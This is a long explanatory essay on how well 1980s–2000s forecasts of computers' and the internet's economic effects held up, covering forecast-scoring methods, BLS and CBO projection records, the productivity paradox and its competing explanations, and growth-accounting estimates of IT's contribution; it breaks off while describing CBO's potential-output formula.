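# How accurately people predicted the economic impact of computers and the internet

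## What was forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

In the 1980s and 1990s, economists, government agencies, consultancies and journalists published many forecasts of how computers and the internet would affect the economy. Some covered national totals, such as output growth or the federal deficit. Others covered jobs, such as how many typists or programmers the country would employ in ten years. Market researchers forecast the number of internet users and the value of online sales, and writers on strategy forecast which countries the new technology would strengthen. Most of the evidence is American because the United States published the longest series of forecasts and official evaluations. Nearly all the target dates have passed, so anyone can now compare the forecasts with the outcomes. A fair comparison takes some preparation, mainly because the official statistics changed along the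 way and people remember bad predictions better than good ones.

### The technology, 1975 to 2002

The technology a forecaster could observe depended heavily on the year. Large organisations had run mainframe computers since the 1950s, but the personal computer dates from the mid-1970s. The Altair 8800 of 1975 sold for $297 without a case and came with 256 bytes of memory. Ed Roberts, a co-founder of the firm that made it, coined the term "personal computer", according to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History*.

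Households took decades to adopt computers. The US Census Bureau first asked about home computers in 1984 and about home internet use in 1997. The shares below come from *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger, 2001).

| Year | Households with a computer | Households using the internet at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2% | not asked |
| 1989 | 15.0% | not asked |
| 1993 | 22.8% | not asked |
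| 1997 | 36.6% | 18.0% |
| 1998 | 42.1% | 26.2% |
| 2000 | 51.0% | 41.5% |

Forecasts from before about 1993 are nearly always about computers in offices and factories rather than the web, because the internet was closed to most business until the 1990s. The National Science Foundation's *Birth of the Commercial Internet* traces it from ARPANET, a Defense Department network that began with four computers in late 1969, to NSFNET, which the foundation launched in 1986 to connect academic researchers with supercomputer centers. NSFNET linked about 2,000 computers in its first year and more than 2 million by 1993. The foundation relaxed its limits on commercial traffic in March 1991, though the wording quoted by Living Internet, a history website, extended access only to companies' research arms doing open scholarly work. That same year, the few commercial networks set up an exchange to pass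 traffic directly to one another, as the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* recounts. The foundation also helped pay for Mosaic, the first freely available web browser, which came out in 1993. It switched NSFNET off on April 30, 1995, as it announced in *NSFNET Program takes next steps in advancing networking* (1995).

Investors then made their own forecast through share prices. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index heavy with technology companies, more than doubled in a year and closed at a record 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000 (Lahart 2003, CNN/Money). By October 9, 2002 it had fallen 78 percent to a low of 1,114.11 (Associated Press 2013), while the broader S&P 500 index lost 44 percent. Internet companies had further to fall. Their shares returned over 1,000 percent in two years, then dropped back to 1998 levels, according to a letter from the dean of NYU Stern, New York University's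 business school. The crash is good evidence about the profits investors had been expecting, but not about how many people went online. A forecaster could be badly wrong about profits and still be right about internet use.

### The terms

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. If a country produces 3 percent more with 1 percent more hours of work, its labor productivity rises by about 2 percent.

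Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labor or more capital does not explain. Economists find it by growth accounting, which splits output growth into contributions:

total factor productivity growth = output growth − (labor's share of income × growth in hours) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

Suppose labor earns 70 percent of income and capital 30 percent, while hours grow 1 percent, capital grows 4 percent and output grows 3 percent. Labor contributes 0.7 points of the growth in output and capital 1.2 points, which leaves 1.1 points for total factor productivity. Computers can add to growth in two ways. Firms that buy more of them give each worker more capital, and firms that learn to build them more cheaply or reorganise work around them raise total factor productivity.

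A projection is a forecast that follows from stated assumptions. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that measures employment and prices, assumed an unemployment rate of 5.4 percent when it projected the economy of 2006; the actual rate was 4.6 percent. Bureau economists insist on distinguishing projections from forecasts. Their *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015) describes forecasts as near-term attempts to predict what will actually happen, and projections as longer-term statements that depend on assumptions and trends. The distinction is real, but people choosing careers or planning budgets use projections as forecasts, so it seems fair to score them as forecasts and to note where an assumption failed.

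A naive forecast is a simple benchmark, usually the last decade's growth rate carried forward. If output grew 2.3 percent a year from 1986 to 1996, the naive forecast for 1996 to 2006 is 2.3 percent.

Absolute percent error is the gap between forecast and outcome, ignoring its sign, divided by the outcome. The Bureau projected a labor force of 148.8 million for 2006, and the actual figure was 151.4 million, an error of 1.7 percent.

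Bias is the average of the errors with their signs kept. One forecast that is 2 points too high and another that is 2 points too low have a bias of zero and an average absolute error of 2 points. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (Congressional Budget Office, 2002) reports both measures because large errors in opposite directions can cancel and make a forecaster look accurate.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 70 percent chance is well calibrated if about seven of them happen.

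### The tests

A forecast first needs a number and a date. "Computers will transform business" can never be proved false because it sets no deadline. Many well-known statements about the internet have the same flaw, and can be scored at most on whether they got the direction of change right.

Predicting only the direction of a change is an easy test, so a good score on it can mean little. In *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, Stekler and Thomas (2005) checked the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of the share of people working or looking for work, for 14 groups by age and sex. The Bureau had predicted the direction of change correctly for 9 of the 14. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in five, so Stekler and Thomas could not rule out luck.

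There is no agreed size of error that separates a good forecast from a bad one. Neal Rosenthal (1997), in the introduction to *Evaluating the 1995 BLS Projections*, proposed leaving the judgment to users, for whom an error did not matter if a perfect forecast would have led to the same decision. That is sensible advice for a student picking a career, but it gives no common scale for comparing forecasters. Percent errors do, provided they refer to the same kind of quantity. Growth of 2.1 percent a year for ten years makes an economy 23 percent larger, and growth of 3.1 percent makes it 36 percent larger. A forecaster who expected the lower rate and got the higher one has missed the growth rate by about a third, but the final size of the economy by only 9 percent. Both figures are correct, so a partisan can choose the one that makes the forecast look better or worse.

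Comparing a forecast with a naive one shows how hard the question was. Stekler and Thomas used a naive forecast because no other organisation had projected the same detailed variables as the Bureau, and they treated beating it as the minimum standard. The Bureau's ten-year projection of the 2006 labor force missed by 1.7 percent, or 2.6 million people. *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections* (Wyatt 2010) found that extending the previous decade's growth would have missed by only 0.8 million. The labor force changes slowly, so nearly anyone could have come close. The Bureau did better on the labor force's component groups. Across the total and ten groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, it beat the naive forecast in 8 cases out of 11.

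Finally, a forecast can be right for the wrong reason. In 1989 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected a labor force of 141.1 million people in 2000, and the outcome was 140.9 million. Stekler and Thomas found that two errors had nearly offset each other. The Census Bureau's population estimate was too low, and the BLS multiplied it by a participation rate that was too high, 69.0 percent against an actual 67.2. With the true population and the same participation rates, the projection would have been 3.8 million too high. The BLS's 1990, 1992 and 1994 projections for 2000 used increasingly accurate participation rates, but all of them missed the labor force by more than the projection published in 1989.

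The accuracy was not always entirely due to luck. Wyatt reports that in the projections for 2006, Bureau staff deliberately raised participation rates slightly because they suspected that the Census Bureau was undercounting immigrants. The adjustment was much smaller than the error it offset. Whether a forecast was right for the right reasons matters a great deal when the subject is technology, since someone who predicted the right growth rate because of, say, defense spending showed no insight into computers.

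All of these tests work better on many forecasts than on one, because a single target year may fall in a boom or a slump. The Bureau's projection for 2010 assumed 4.0 percent unemployment, but the actual rate was 9.6 percent in the aftermath of a financial crisis. The recession caused most of the projection's error on jobs.

### Why calibration is mostly out of reach

Calibration can be strictly measured only when forecasters state probabilities, and few in this period did. The nearest thing was a set of scenarios in Saunders (1991), *The U.S. economy into the 21st century*, which presented the Bureau's projections of annual growth from 1990 to 2005 as 1.5 percent (low), 2.3 percent (moderate) and 2.9 percent (high). Because the Bureau gave no probabilities for this range, a critic who sees an outcome outside it cannot tell whether the Bureau had thought such a result nearly impossible or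 only somewhat unlikely. Rosenthal notes that the Bureau and its readers had seldom used the high and low versions, and that the Bureau prepared only the moderate one for 1996 to 2006.

Probabilities alone would not have been enough to measure calibration, which also requires a large number of forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office, which supplies Congress with economic and budget estimates, had only 25 two-year forecasts to examine in 2002. It warned that one more observation can flip the sign of the average error in such a small sample, and that its record was not a statistically reliable guide to future errors. We can still check more loosely whether outcomes fell inside the ranges people gave and whether the confidence of their language matched their results.

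### Famous mistakes and complete records

Many people know this history through collections of bad predictions, such as an executive's claim that home computers had no use or a columnist's that the internet would fade. These collections are nearly worthless as evidence of accuracy, because the collector chooses each prediction after the outcome is known, and chooses it for being wrong. They also don't show how many predictions the collector could have chosen from. If one compiler finds fifty absurd predictions among a thousand and another finds fifty among sixty, their books will look the same, even though the second group of forecasters did far worse.

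Celebrated prophets benefit from the opposite bias. Hundreds of people guessed about the future of computing, so a few were bound to describe something like the present, and admirers quote those few. In both cases, the quotation is often an offhand remark with no number in it.

A complete series by one agency avoids most of this. The agency commits to figures in advance, on a schedule, and someone scores the inaccurate forecasts along with the accurate ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics evaluates its past projections each time a target year arrives, according to Rosenthal, and it lists evaluations going back to a 1969 article on manpower projections for the 1960s. The Congressional Budget Office likewise assembled the forecasts it had published early in each year from 1976 to 2000.

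These records have weaknesses too. The agencies mostly evaluate their own forecasts, although the Bureau did hire Stekler and Thomas from outside. The Bureau's 1997 evaluation also left out the 1982–95 projections, because the Bureau had since changed its classification of occupations, and Wyatt could match only about half of the occupations projected in 1996. No one excluded these cases because the forecasts were wrong, but statisticians probably redraw categories most where work is changing fastest, so the missing occupations may include some of those that computers affected most. Official forecasters also tend to be cautious, so their record doesn't show how accurate the enthusiasts were, or the consultancies, for whom the evidence is less complete and the selection problem harder to avoid.

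### One projection with four scores

Even a complete record needs a fixed outcome to score against, and economic growth doesn't have one. In November 1997 the Bureau projected that real GDP, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the country produces, would grow 2.1 percent a year from 1996 to 2006. Wyatt gives the outcome as 3.1 percent, a large miss of a full percentage point a year for ten years.

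Much of it comes from changes in how output is measured. The Bureau made its projection in 1992 dollars, but the official accounts used 2000 dollars by the time Wyatt scored it. Restating the projection in 2000 dollars raises it from 2.1 percent to 2.5. The definition of output had also changed. Until 1999, government statisticians counted business spending on software as investment only when the software came built into equipment. They treated other software spending as an input used up in production, which GDP excludes. In 1999 they reclassified that spending as investment and revised the earlier figures to match. Together, the new price base and definitions raised measured growth for 1986 to 1996 from 2.3 percent a year to 2.9. The Bureau's staff would presumably have projected faster growth if they had known the revised history, so Wyatt's alternative method adds the same 0.6 percentage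 points to the original 2.1 percent, giving 2.7.

The Bureau revisited the projection in 2015, after the base year had changed again. The last row here comes from its table, *BLS projected growth rate compared with naïve and actual growth rates*.

| Basis of comparison | Projected growth per year | Actual growth per year | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection as published in 1997 | 2.1% | 3.1% | 1.0 |
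| Restated in 2000 dollars | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.6 |
| Raised by the revision to 1986–96 growth | 2.7% | 3.1% | 0.4 |
| Restated in 2005 dollars | 2.5% | 3.2% | 0.7 |

Wyatt attributes about half of the original one-point gap to the revisions and another 0.2 points to a labor force that grew faster than projected. That leaves 0.3 points for the Bureau's economic model, which overestimated unemployment and put productivity growth at less than half its eventual rate.

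Data revisions change the size of the Bureau's error more than they change how it compares with a naive forecast. On the 2015 figures, carrying the previous decade's growth rate forward gives a forecast of 2.7 percent, which misses by 0.6 of a point before rounding, slightly less than the Bureau's 0.7. Nobody in 1997 could have known that revised rate, but the rate published at the time, 2.3 percent, would also have been a little closer than the Bureau's 2.1.

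Sometimes the statistic that was forecast is no longer published. The Congressional Budget Office found that it had no official figure to compare with its forecasts of early 1984 and 1985, because they referred to output in 1972 dollars, a series that statisticians discontinued in late 1985. It used a single later index for every year instead. This makes the errors comparable with one another, but it judges old forecasts against a measure the forecasters did not have.

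The 1999 revision also makes forecasts about computers harder to score, because software is part of the technology whose effects people were trying to predict. The revision made a 1990 forecast that information technology would raise measured growth look somewhat more accurate, and a sceptical forecast somewhat less so, without any change in what firms had produced.

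## How much growth economists expected from computers, and how much came

In July 1987 Robert Solow, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize later that year, wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, recalls that economists almost overnight began to treat this aside as the leading economic puzzle of the late twentieth century. They called it the productivity paradox because measured productivity had grown slowly even though American firms had invested heavily in computers through the 1970s and 1980s.

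David and a fellow economic historian, Moses Abramovitz, estimated that US total factor productivity grew about 1.4 percent a year from 1929 to 1966 but only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. According to official figures published in 1998, labor productivity grew 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, more than two percentage points slower than from 1950 to 1972.

Economists disagreed about what would come next, but few gave numbers. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in July 1996 that computers and telecommunications had fundamentally changed the structure of the American economy. The economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt warned in 1997 of a long transition whose problems would change but not go away. Neither view included a growth rate or a date, so neither can be scored directly. The explanations of the paradox are more useful because each implies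 something about how productivity would later change.

| Explanation of the paradox | What it implied for later years |
|---|---|
| Computers were too small a part of the capital stock to matter | Their contribution should grow as their share of income grows |
| Firms had to reorganise before computers paid off | Gains should arrive late, and in the industries that use computers |
| Statisticians missed much of the new output | Measured gains might never appear |
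| Computers mainly moved profit from one firm to another | National totals should not change |

Redistribution, in the bottom row, means that one firm gains from computers at its rivals' expense. For example, an airline that buys better pricing software may fill its planes with a rival's passengers. The airline profits from the investment, but the rival loses about as much, and the total number of passengers stays the same. Erik Brynjolfsson discussed this possibility in a 1993 survey, *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*.

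### A small share of income

Growth accounting can treat computers as a separate kind of capital:

contribution of computers = computers' share of income × growth of the computer stock

*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, by the Federal Reserve economists Oliner and Sichel (2000), reports that the stock of computer hardware in American business, adjusted for quality, grew by 31.4 percent a year from 1974 to 1990. (These are logarithmic rates, which run lower than ordinary percentages when growth is this fast.) But hardware's share of income was only 1.0 percent. Multiplying the two gives hardware's contribution to output growth, 0.31 percentage points a year. From 1996 to 1999 the stock grew by 36.0 percent a year and hardware's share was 1.8 percent, which gives 0.65 points. The stock grew only a little faster in the later period, so most of the doubling came from the larger share.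 Oliner and Sichel multiplied year by year and got 0.28 and 0.62 points.

Nobody can observe computers' share of income directly, because a firm earns its revenue from machines, buildings and staff together. Oliner and Sichel inferred it from what a computer must earn to be worth buying. In 1997 a typical investment returned about 4 percent after costs. A personal computer lost about 30 percent of its value a year to depreciation and another 34 percent because the price of computing was falling. It therefore had to bring in about 68 percent of its value every year to match other investments. At that rate, a stock of personal computers worth 2.5 percent of a year's output would earn 1.7 percent of income.

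This calculation assumes that firms earned the return they needed on their computers. If a company bought a million dollars' worth of computers and never used them, the accounts would still record a positive contribution from computers, and the loss would show up as lower total factor productivity. So growth accounting can show that there were too few computers to have produced a boom by 1990, but it can't show that the investment was paying off.

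*Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth* examined 600 large US firms from 1987 to 1994, in the middle of the supposed productivity paradox, and found that computers made a positive and statistically significant contribution to output growth from one year to the next. This suggests that computers were useful to the firms that had them, at least the large ones. It doesn't rule out the possibility that firms gained at their rivals' expense, since an airline that takes passengers from a rival also shows higher output.

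Oliner and Sichel first argued in 1994 that computing equipment was still too small a fraction of the capital stock for anyone to have expected much from it by the early 1990s. Many observers were then asking why billions of dollars of computers had not revived productivity. Restating their argument in 2000, Oliner and Sichel attributed this apparent puzzle to unrealistic expectations.

### The speed-up after 1995

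Then productivity growth rose. The table gives Oliner and Sichel's breakdown for American business outside farming, in percentage points a year. "Chips" means the semiconductors in computers.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.66 |
| From more information technology per hour worked | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| From more of other capital per hour worked | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
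| From a more skilled workforce | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| From total factor productivity in making computers and their chips | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| From all other total factor productivity | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.78 |

Labor productivity growth rose by 1.05 percentage points between the first and second halves of the 1990s. The use of information technology accounted for 0.46 points of the increase and greater efficiency in making computers for 0.26, together about two-thirds.

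The estimate of productivity growth among computer makers is inferred from prices. If chip prices fall steeply while chip makers pay the same as before for labor and materials, the makers must be getting more out of each input, or they would go bankrupt. Oliner and Sichel considered whether weak demand during the Asian financial crisis had pushed prices down instead. If it had, profit margins should have shrunk, but those of Intel, the largest chip maker, rose from 20 percent in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99. One company's margins are weak evidence, as they acknowledged. If the estimate is right, the makers of computers and their chips produced nearly two-fifths of all total factor productivity growth in business, though they accounted for a tiny share of business output.

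In *Raising the Speed Limit*, Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) used a different set of accounts and reached similar conclusions. They found that labor productivity grew 2.4 percent a year from 1995 to 1998, about a percentage point faster than in the first half of the decade. More capital per hour worked added 0.49 points to the growth rate and faster total factor productivity growth added 0.63, while slower improvement in workforce skills subtracted 0.12. They credited computer hardware with 0.46 points of annual output growth in the late 1990s, up from less than 0.1 points in 1959–73, and software and communications equipment with another 0.30.

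Jorgenson and Stiroh's total for information technology, 0.76 points, is well below Oliner and Sichel's 1.08. Most of the difference comes from accounting choices. Jorgenson and Stiroh counted the services that people get from their own homes, cars and appliances as output, so business computers made up a smaller part of the economy they measured. They also assumed that new equipment takes a year to become productive, which matters when purchases are soaring.

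Other assumptions changed the estimates much more. Karl Whelan, also at the Federal Reserve, treated old computers as fully productive until firms scrapped them, and estimated that hardware alone added 0.82 percentage points a year to growth in 1996–98. Michael Kiley, another colleague, assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's normal work and that the disruption grows with the rate of investment. On that assumption, he estimated that hardware had lowered growth by about 0.3 points a year since the mid-1970s and would start adding about half a point a year only once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought Kiley overstated the disruption, because computer systems need training and support long after installation. Economists who agreed on what firms had bought could still disagree on whether the purchases had so far helped or hurt growth.

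Online commerce contributed little to this growth. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online saved 10 percent of the cost. The same goods would then have cost $150 billion through ordinary channels, so the saving was $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of a business economy of about $7 trillion. Spread over four years, that is well under 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. The spread of the internet probably did raise investment in computers and networks, but the table already includes that effect.

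The small-share explanation implied that computers' contribution to growth would rise with their share of income, and both did rise. But the share rose only from 1.4 percent in 1991–95 to 1.8 percent in 1996–99, while growth in the hardware stock jumped from 17.5 to 36.0 percent a year. Someone in 1995 who correctly guessed the later share, but assumed that the stock would keep growing at its recent pace, would have predicted that hardware would add 0.32 percentage points a year to growth, and it added nearly twice that. The formula was sound, but to forecast with it an economist also had to foresee an investment boom, which followed a sudden speeding up of the fall in computer prices. By Jorgenson and Stiroh's figures, those prices fell 15 percent a year in 1990–95 and 28 percent a year in 1995–98.

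### Narrow gains, or temporary ones

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University was the best-known sceptic of the boom. In June 1999 he argued that better production of computers accounted for the entire rise in the trend of productivity growth, and that the rest of the economy had gained nothing lasting from using them. Computer makers' contribution to overall productivity growth is their own productivity growth multiplied by their share of output. In Gordon's updated figures, which Oliner and Sichel report, computer makers raised their labor productivity by 25.1 percent a year before 1995 and produced 0.9 percent of business output, so they contributed 0.23 percentage points. After 1995 they raised their productivity by 35.1 percent a year and produced about 1.5 percent of output, so they contributed 0.53 points. The increase of 0.3 points matches Gordon's original estimate of the whole rise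 in the trend.

Growth had risen by more than that. Gordon attributed most of the rest to the business cycle, since productivity usually grows faster when a boom keeps staff and machines busy. His finding of no gain among computer users depended on subtracting this effect.

Oliner and Sichel replied that the official revision of 1999, which changed the treatment of software, also changed Gordon's result. On the new data, his estimate of the rise in the trend went up to 0.5 points, and computer makers still explained only 0.3 of it. They also doubted that anyone could separate trend from cycle in the middle of an expansion, and did not try. In defending their arithmetic this way, they conceded that their two-thirds might include some temporary growth.

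Jorgenson and Stiroh came closer to Gordon's view that the gains were narrow than their title suggests. They traced most of the improvement in total factor productivity to the industries that made computers, chips and similar equipment. Finance, insurance, real estate and other services had invested heavily in information technology, but their productivity still grew slowly. Poor measurement may explain some of that slow growth, since a unit of banking is hard to define. But Jorgenson and Stiroh found little evidence that benefits spilled over from the makers of the technology to its users, beyond the ordinary return on the equipment.

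Jorgenson and Stiroh argued that growth projections for the following years should be raised, but warned that the gains depended on continued rapid progress in a few industries. Oliner and Sichel suspected that a sizable part of the boost would last for several years. Both forecasts were right for about four years. Productivity kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession, which suggests that the boom was not purely cyclical, but growth slowed after 2004.

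*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), a later estimate by Oliner and Sichel with David Byrne, covers all three periods. Its figures, rounded here, include both the use and the production of information technology.

| | Labor productivity growth per year | Points from information technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–95 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| 2004–12 | 1.6% | 0.6 |

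Information technology accounts for about half of the speed-up and somewhat more than half of the slowdown. It continued to contribute to growth after the speed-up ended. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an estimate that it has supplied more than a third of all productivity improvement since 1974. Gordon was wrong that users of computers gained nothing, but largely right that the country had not moved to a permanently faster rate of growth.

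Overall productivity growth stayed high just after 2000, even though firms cut their technology spending after the crash and the contributions from making and using technology both declined. Firms may have been learning to use what they had bought in the 1990s. Kiley's model, which had looked eccentric, also implies better productivity growth once an investment boom ends. Other causes are possible, such as firms cutting staff because profits were falling.

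### Waiting for firms to reorganise

In 1990, years before the boom, David used the history of the electric motor to propose that firms needed time to learn. A factory of the 1880s ran all its machines from one steam engine or water wheel, through turning shafts and leather belts. Over the next fifty years manufacturers replaced this system with electric motors on individual machines, as Devine (1983) recounts in *From Shafts to Wires*. The new arrangement used less energy. More important, according to Devine, it let factories get more output from the same capital and labor. An owner who connected one large electric motor to the old shafts missed most of that benefit, because the machines still had to stand wherever the shafts ran.

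Factories adopted electric motors slowly. By David's account, the first central power stations opened in 1881, but at the end of that decade motors supplied less than half a percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. They supplied about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and passed 50 percent only in the 1920s. Total factor productivity in manufacturing surged between 1919 and 1929, about forty years after the first power stations opened, and David found a strong link between the surge and the spread of motors on individual machines.

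David expected computers to follow a similar course, for similar reasons. Firms would need new skills, new forms of organisation and new habits before the machines raised productivity. He also thought the personal computer had made the first stage worse. In the 1970s some suppliers sold systems designed for one kind of work, such as word processing or running a newspaper. General-purpose machines and software displaced them in the 1980s. Office workers produced more reports, and better-looking ones, but departments worked together much as before. Many companies used personal computers largely as terminals for the old mainframe. Staff also had to learn new features with each new version of the software.

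*Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* supports David's emphasis on organisation over equipment. It measured how far the typical mainframe in use lagged behind the best available between 1968 and 1983. The gap was never more than six or seven years, and typical machines improved as fast as the best ones. If the benefits took much longer than that to appear, something other than waiting for hardware must have delayed them.

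David published no dates for a surge in productivity from computers, but his analogy with electric power implies some. He counted the age of modern computing from the microprocessor of about 1971. The first power stations preceded the surge of 1919–29 by 38 to 48 years, and adding the same lag to 1971 gives 2009 to 2019. He also judged that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric power had in manufacturing around 1900, and counting forward from there puts the start of the surge at about 2007. Productivity growth actually rose around 1995 and faded before either of these start dates. If treated as a forecast, the analogy was more than a decade late, and it placed the boom in years of unusually slow growth.

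A defender of the analogy with electrification could start counting from the first business mainframes in the 1950s, which would put the surge in the 1990s, as the analogy requires, but being able to choose the start date this way weakens the argument. David's own comparison also depends heavily on which series one picks. He measured computerisation by computers' share of all the services that business equipment provides, which rose from 0.56 percent in 1979 to 13.8 percent in 1990 and 18.4 percent in 1992. When the series was extended to 1997, it had risen about as much in 18 years as electrification had in 25, so computers seemed to be spreading faster. David replied that the right comparison was with the smaller motors that drove individual machines. Their share of power had grown 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914, close to the 26.4 percent a year by which the computer share had grown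 from 1979 to 1997. But he turned to this comparison only after the more obvious one had failed to produce a match.

David also attached broad qualifications to the argument. He wrote in January 2000 that such transitions take "decades, rather than years", and that nothing guaranteed a good result, because firms might spend heavily on methods they later abandoned. This may well be true, but it would have been consistent with a boom in 1995, a boom in 2015 or no boom at all. He still described a strong resurgence as a future possibility, although the fastest growth in a generation had begun four years earlier. In their September 1999 paper, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright likewise saw only "portents" of a faster phase to come.

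David was right about the direction. In 1990, when many people dismissed computers as oversold, he argued that weak results so far were poor evidence about the long run. The gains also came quickly by historical standards. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power did little for British productivity until after 1830, several decades into the Industrial Revolution. Kishtainy calls the gains from information technology unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early effects of steam.

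### Output that the statistics miss

Measured output leaves out some benefits. David's examples include round-the-clock telephone booking for airlines and worldwide hotel reservation networks, which made life easier for customers without adding to those industries' recorded output. Measured growth is also too low when a price index overstates inflation, because statisticians calculate real output by dividing the money value of sales by the index. New products tend to fall in price fastest early on, and the index often includes them only later, so it misses those falls.

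A measurement error can explain a slowdown, though, only if it gets worse over time. If statisticians miss half a percentage point of growth every year, true growth is half a percentage point higher than measured in every period, and the drop from one period to the next stays the same.

David checked whether measurement errors had grown enough to explain the slowdown that began around 1970. A government commission had concluded in the mid-1990s that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 points a year. David supposed that output figures had no such error before 1966 and an error of 0.6 to 1.1 points afterwards. He thought this extremely dubious, but even then total factor productivity growth would have fallen by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The economy had also shifted towards industries whose output is hard to measure. Construction, trade, finance and other services rose from about 50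 percent of private output in 1947–69 to about 60 percent in 1969–90, but that shift explains less than 12 percent of the slowdown in labor productivity.

David found the growing number of new products the most promising explanation. He calculated, on rough assumptions, that recently introduced goods rose from about 9 percent of the items in an average supermarket in 1975 to 46 percent in 1992. Some of these were surely trivial variations, so the figures show that measurement could have worsened, but not how much growth the statistics missed.

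Free online services raise a different issue, because GDP counts what people pay. If a family stops buying printed encyclopedias and uses Wikipedia instead, GDP falls by the price of the books, although the family probably has a better reference work. An advertiser's payments to a search engine do enter the national accounts, but they reflect what the advertiser gains, which may be very different from what the searcher gains. GDP leaves out consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it.

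Researchers have estimated the value of free online services by asking people how much money they would accept to go without them. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered each Facebook user a randomly chosen sum to give up the service for a month. They enforced the choices of a few users picked at random, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and about $38 in 2017. In larger surveys with no money at stake, the median person wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year, $8,400 to give up email and $3,600 to give up digital maps.

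The Facebook figures are more believable than the survey figures because real payments were possible. But they measure the value of staying on Facebook while one's friends are still there. If Facebook didn't exist, people might have other ways to keep in touch. The figure for search engines would be about a third of an average American income. Many people could not do their jobs without a search engine and may have answered with that in mind.

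In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson tested whether missing value of this kind could explain why productivity growth fell after 2004. Labor productivity grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. Had the faster rate continued, the US would have produced about $3 trillion more in 2015, or roughly $9,000 per person. Syverson found that published estimates of the surplus from the internet fell far short of that. He also found that the slowdown had hit dozens of countries, and that its size was unrelated to how heavily they used or produced information technology. If the missing output came from the industries that make and service this technology, they would have had to grow several times as fast as recorded.

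I don't think the 2019 survey weakens the first of these arguments much. Its $17,500 figure for search engines alone is more than the missing $9,000, but the two figures measure different things.

People would also demand very large sums to give up running water or antibiotics, and GDP has never included that value either. Search engines and email were already widely used before 2004, so only the growth in their value since then could offset a slowdown.

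Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf asked the same question in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), starting with computer hardware. They agreed that official price indexes had understated improvements in equipment. But the US made more of that equipment at home during the boom than it did later, so correcting the error raises growth in 1995–2004 by more than growth afterwards, and makes the slowdown in labor productivity slightly larger. They also argued that free services mostly improve people's leisure time rather than business productivity, so these benefits cannot explain why business productivity slowed.

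### Which explanation predicted best

The explanation that computers mainly moved profit between firms held up worst. If it were right, national productivity would not have risen by a full point with information technology behind most of the increase. Firms surely bought some computers to compete for customers, and growth accounting can't separate out that spending, but redistribution can't have been the main effect.

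The mismeasurement explanation did little better as a forecast. The gains appeared in the official statistics after 1995, and attempts to attribute either slowdown to worsening measurement errors were unsuccessful. Mismeasurement is still a good reason to distrust GDP as a measure of what the internet did for people's lives, but that is a separate claim from saying it explains the productivity paradox.

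The small-share explanation has the best record. It accounted quantitatively for the weak results of the 1970s and 1980s, and its formula gave the right direction of change when investment took off. It would also have been the easiest to disprove, because a boom in the computer stock with flat productivity would have been strong evidence against it. But it took investment as given and left out the efficiency of computer makers, which accounted for about a quarter of the speed-up.

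David's explanation may be the more accurate account of what happened inside firms, and it makes the continued growth after 2000 easier to understand. It was much weaker as a forecast. Readers in 1990 could rightly conclude from it that they shouldn't give up on computers, but not whether the gains would take five years or thirty, or how large they would be.

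## Official forecasts of productivity and the budget

Unlike academic economists debating the productivity paradox, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had to put a number on future productivity growth. Each winter it estimates for Congress how much tax the government will collect over the coming years, and tax receipts depend heavily on economic growth. The White House publishes its own estimates with the president's budget, and the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* publishes the average of about 50 private forecasters' predictions. All of these forecasts required an assumption about productivity, which computers were about to change, though none was specifically about computers. The forecasts turned out too low for most of the 1990s and too high for most of the period after 2000.

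### How forecasters projected growth

Arnold (2001), in *CBO's Method for Estimating Potential Output*, describes a ten-year projection in two stages. For the first two years the CBO forecasts the ups and downs of the business cycle. For the other eight it assumes that output moves gradually towards its potential, the highest level the economy can sustain without rising inflation. A ten-year forecast is therefore mostly a forecast of potential output. For business outside farming, which produced 76 percent of GDP in 2000, the CBO used this formula:

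growth in potential output = 0.7 × growth in hours + 0.3 × growth in capital + growth in total factor productivity

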